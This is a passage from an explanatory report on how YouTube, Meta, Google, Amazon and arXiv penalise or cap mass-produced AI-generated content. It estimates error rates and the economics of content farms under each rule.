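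They report that fewer than 1% of penalties were overturned. Jim Louderback, a newsletter writer whose analysis Fstoppers summarises, notes that this figure counts only creators who appealed and won. One per cent of 50,000 groups is 500 groups, or about 1,300 channels. If 5% of penalties were wrong, as in the tests, 6,500 channels would be affected. The true error rate could lie between 1% and 5%, because some innocent owners never appeal, while the requirement for a connected group should remove some mistakes.

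Louderback also notes that honest media companies share templates, post on a schedule and run several channels from one office. These habits make them efficient but also make them resemble a slop network. A reinstated channel doesn't recover the views it lost or the momentum it had with the recommendation system.

Creators who never show their faces have complained most. Narrators, makers of explainer videos and producers of ambient sound have run faceless channels for years without AI. Constantin reports that YouTube's ranking now favours hosts who appear on camera over these creators. A visible host is a poor sign of human work, since the political network Semafor reported on used real actors and many faceless channels have a single careful author.

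If YouTube does favour faces, a creator who doesn't show theirs loses views without any formal penalty. YouTube has to notify a creator whose channel it demonetises, and the creator can contest the decision. It sends no notice when its recommendation system starts showing a video to half as many people, so the creator has nothing to appeal.

### Meta's rules on copying

Meta mainly targets accounts that repost other people's work. In July 2025 it announced that Facebook accounts which repeatedly reuse others' videos, photos or text without meaningful changes would lose access to payments for a time, and that it would show all their posts to fewer people. When its software finds duplicates, Meta favours the original. Three months earlier, it had announced similar penalties for accounts that try to win extra views with long, irrelevant captions or by posting the same material from hundreds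 of accounts.

Meta said it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of 2025, and had removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated well-known creators. These counts don't show how much less slop people saw or how much less its makers earned, and no outsider has measured either.

A rule against copying can even encourage producers to generate clips with AI. Dubbing popular clips from Douyin costs them almost nothing but exposes them to penalties for reuse. Generating a new clip costs perhaps $1, and the result matches no earlier upload. An operator who expects to lose a $500 monthly payout for copying would do better to spend $100 generating 100 new clips.

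Meta has also increased the reward for some newcomers by guaranteeing payments to people with at least 100,000 followers on other platforms. This threshold is a form of screening because most people take years to reach it, but Xiaonan has six TikTok accounts above it.

### Google's rules for search

Before generative AI became common, product reviews written for commission already filled the top of search results. Bevendorff (2024) examined the results for 7,392 product searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Most of the high-ranking reviews earned commission from links to shops, and a significant number were outright spam. A simple search program used for comparison returned far fewer of both, so commercial ranking systems were favouring pages designed to rank well. Changes to Google's ranking reduced the spam only temporarily.

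In March 2024 Google changed its spam rules, as Pierce, in *Google is starting to squash more spam and AI in search results*, reported at the time. Three practices became violations:

- Scaled content abuse means publishing many pages mainly to influence search rankings and not to help readers. The rule applies whether people, software or both produced the pages.
- Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address and using its old reputation to make poor pages rank. AutoBait's sites used many such addresses.
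- Site reputation abuse means placing outside material, such as a page of discount codes, on a respected site so that it ranks well.

Google's earlier rule covered automatically generated text. The new one depends on purpose and volume, so Google doesn't need to prove that AI wrote a page. Its software detects most violations, and employees can also penalize a site manually. Penalties range from a lower ranking to removal from Google's results.

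Google said in April 2024 that its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, more than the 40% it had expected. It didn't publish the measurements behind that figure.

Ian Nuttall, a web publisher, was tracking about 49,000 sites and found that 837 had disappeared from Google in the first weeks. Together they had received about 20.7 million search visits a month. Originality.ai, which sells AI-detection software, found AI-generated text on all the removed sites it checked, and half of those sites had it in at least 90% of their articles. This doesn't show that AI text caused the removals, because there was no matching check of the sites that survived.

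Removal was close to a total loss for the owners, but at a $6 RPM the average site had been earning only about $148 a month. Suppose a farm generates 1,000 articles for $13, registers a domain for $10 and earns $148 a month for six months before Google removes it. It takes in about $890 on costs of $23, not counting the operator's time, and can then start again at a new address.

Analysts who follow sites with mass-produced AI articles have often seen the pattern Fstoppers describes, in which a site grows rapidly, peaks, then collapses once Google's systems have gathered enough evidence. For such a site, the speed of detection matters more than the severity of the penalty. If Google caught the farm in two weeks, the farm would earn about $70, and much less if it had only begun to rank. Google has run several spam updates since, including in June and December 2024 and August 2025, but months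 can pass between them.

Search Engine Land's *The implosion of the blogging-for-dollars revenue model*, an opinion piece by the search consultant Carolyn Shelby, argues that cheap advert-funded sites are finished because advertising rates have declined for years, readers leave pages crowded with pop-ups, and AI now answers the simple questions these sites relied on. Shelby advises publishers to replace 1,000 thin articles with ten useful ones. That is good advice for a publisher who pays writers, but less convincing for someone whose articles cost a cent each. DoubleVerify's count of advert requests on slop pages rose more than fourfold during 2026.

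AI articles make up a much smaller share of search results than of the web as a whole, though other causes may explain part of that gap. Farms can also reach readers through Google's news recommendations, as Brown Brothers Media did, or pay for visitors. Google also sells advertising, so it could cut these farms' income, yet many of the machine-written sites that He and Govindan studied carry its AdSense code.

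Publishers say Google's rules unfairly penalize them too. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was wrongly demoting news sites in its search results for carrying material from commercial partners. That material helps some newspapers pay for reporting.

### Upload caps

A cap limits n, the number of items, regardless of their quality or whether AI made them. In September 2023 Amazon limited publishers on its self-publishing service to three new titles a day. That allows 1,095 books a year, so the limit wouldn't affect an honest author, but an operator with ten accounts could still publish 10,950. Amazon also requires publishers to tell it about AI-generated text, but it doesn't tell buyers. It has published no figures showing whether the number of generated books fell.

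The research server arXiv set a much tighter limit of two submissions a month per person from 1 October, which its staff called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose again to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

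Submissions might have risen further without the cap. But most researchers post fewer than two papers a month, so it restricts only a minority. And if a paper has five authors, any of them who hasn't reached the cap can submit it.

Scientists publish on arXiv to win jobs, grants and recognition, not advertising money or royalties. arXiv can limit the volume of papers, but it can't withhold those rewards. Platforms that pay creators have more influence over them.

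A cap could do more on YouTube, where a new Shorts channel has 90 days to reach 10 million views. If one clip in 1,000 gets 5 million views, as in the earlier example, the channel needs two hits. An operator who posts 21 clips a day has about a 56% chance of getting them in time. With a limit of three clips a day per channel, the operator could post the same number by running seven channels, but two hits would have to land on the same channel. The chance that any of the seven qualified would fall to about 20%.

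The limit would work because views on one channel don't count towards another's threshold. Operators could weaken it by running more channels, though a system like Google's would then find it easier to spot the channels as a group.

### Replacement accounts and other platforms

YouTube forbids people who have lost a channel from opening another to get round the penalty, and can close all their channels if they do. But it has to recognise them first, and a new name, device and payment account can hide the connection. Someone with 20 channels can also keep running the other 19 while replacing one.

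The qualifying thresholds make replacing a channel more expensive. On the same assumptions, the clips that a new Shorts channel needs to qualify cost about $2,000. If the channel earns $500 a month after costs, the operator breaks even after four months of payment. When YouTube doubles the threshold in February 2027, the cost will rise to $4,000 and the time to eight months. Honest newcomers, who have only one channel to try with, will face the same barrier.

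Operators can also post the same clips elsewhere, so a penalty on one platform removes only part of a clip's income, as with songs sent to several streaming services. Suppose a one-minute clip costs $1 to make and gets 5,000 paid views on YouTube Shorts, at 20 cents per thousand, and 5,000 on TikTok, at 40 cents per thousand. It earns $1 on YouTube and $2 on TikTok. If YouTube stops paying, the operator still makes a $1 profit on each clip and has no reason to make fewer. If TikTok also stopped paying, the operator would lose $1 on every clip and would need another source of income, such as selling lessons, to keep going.
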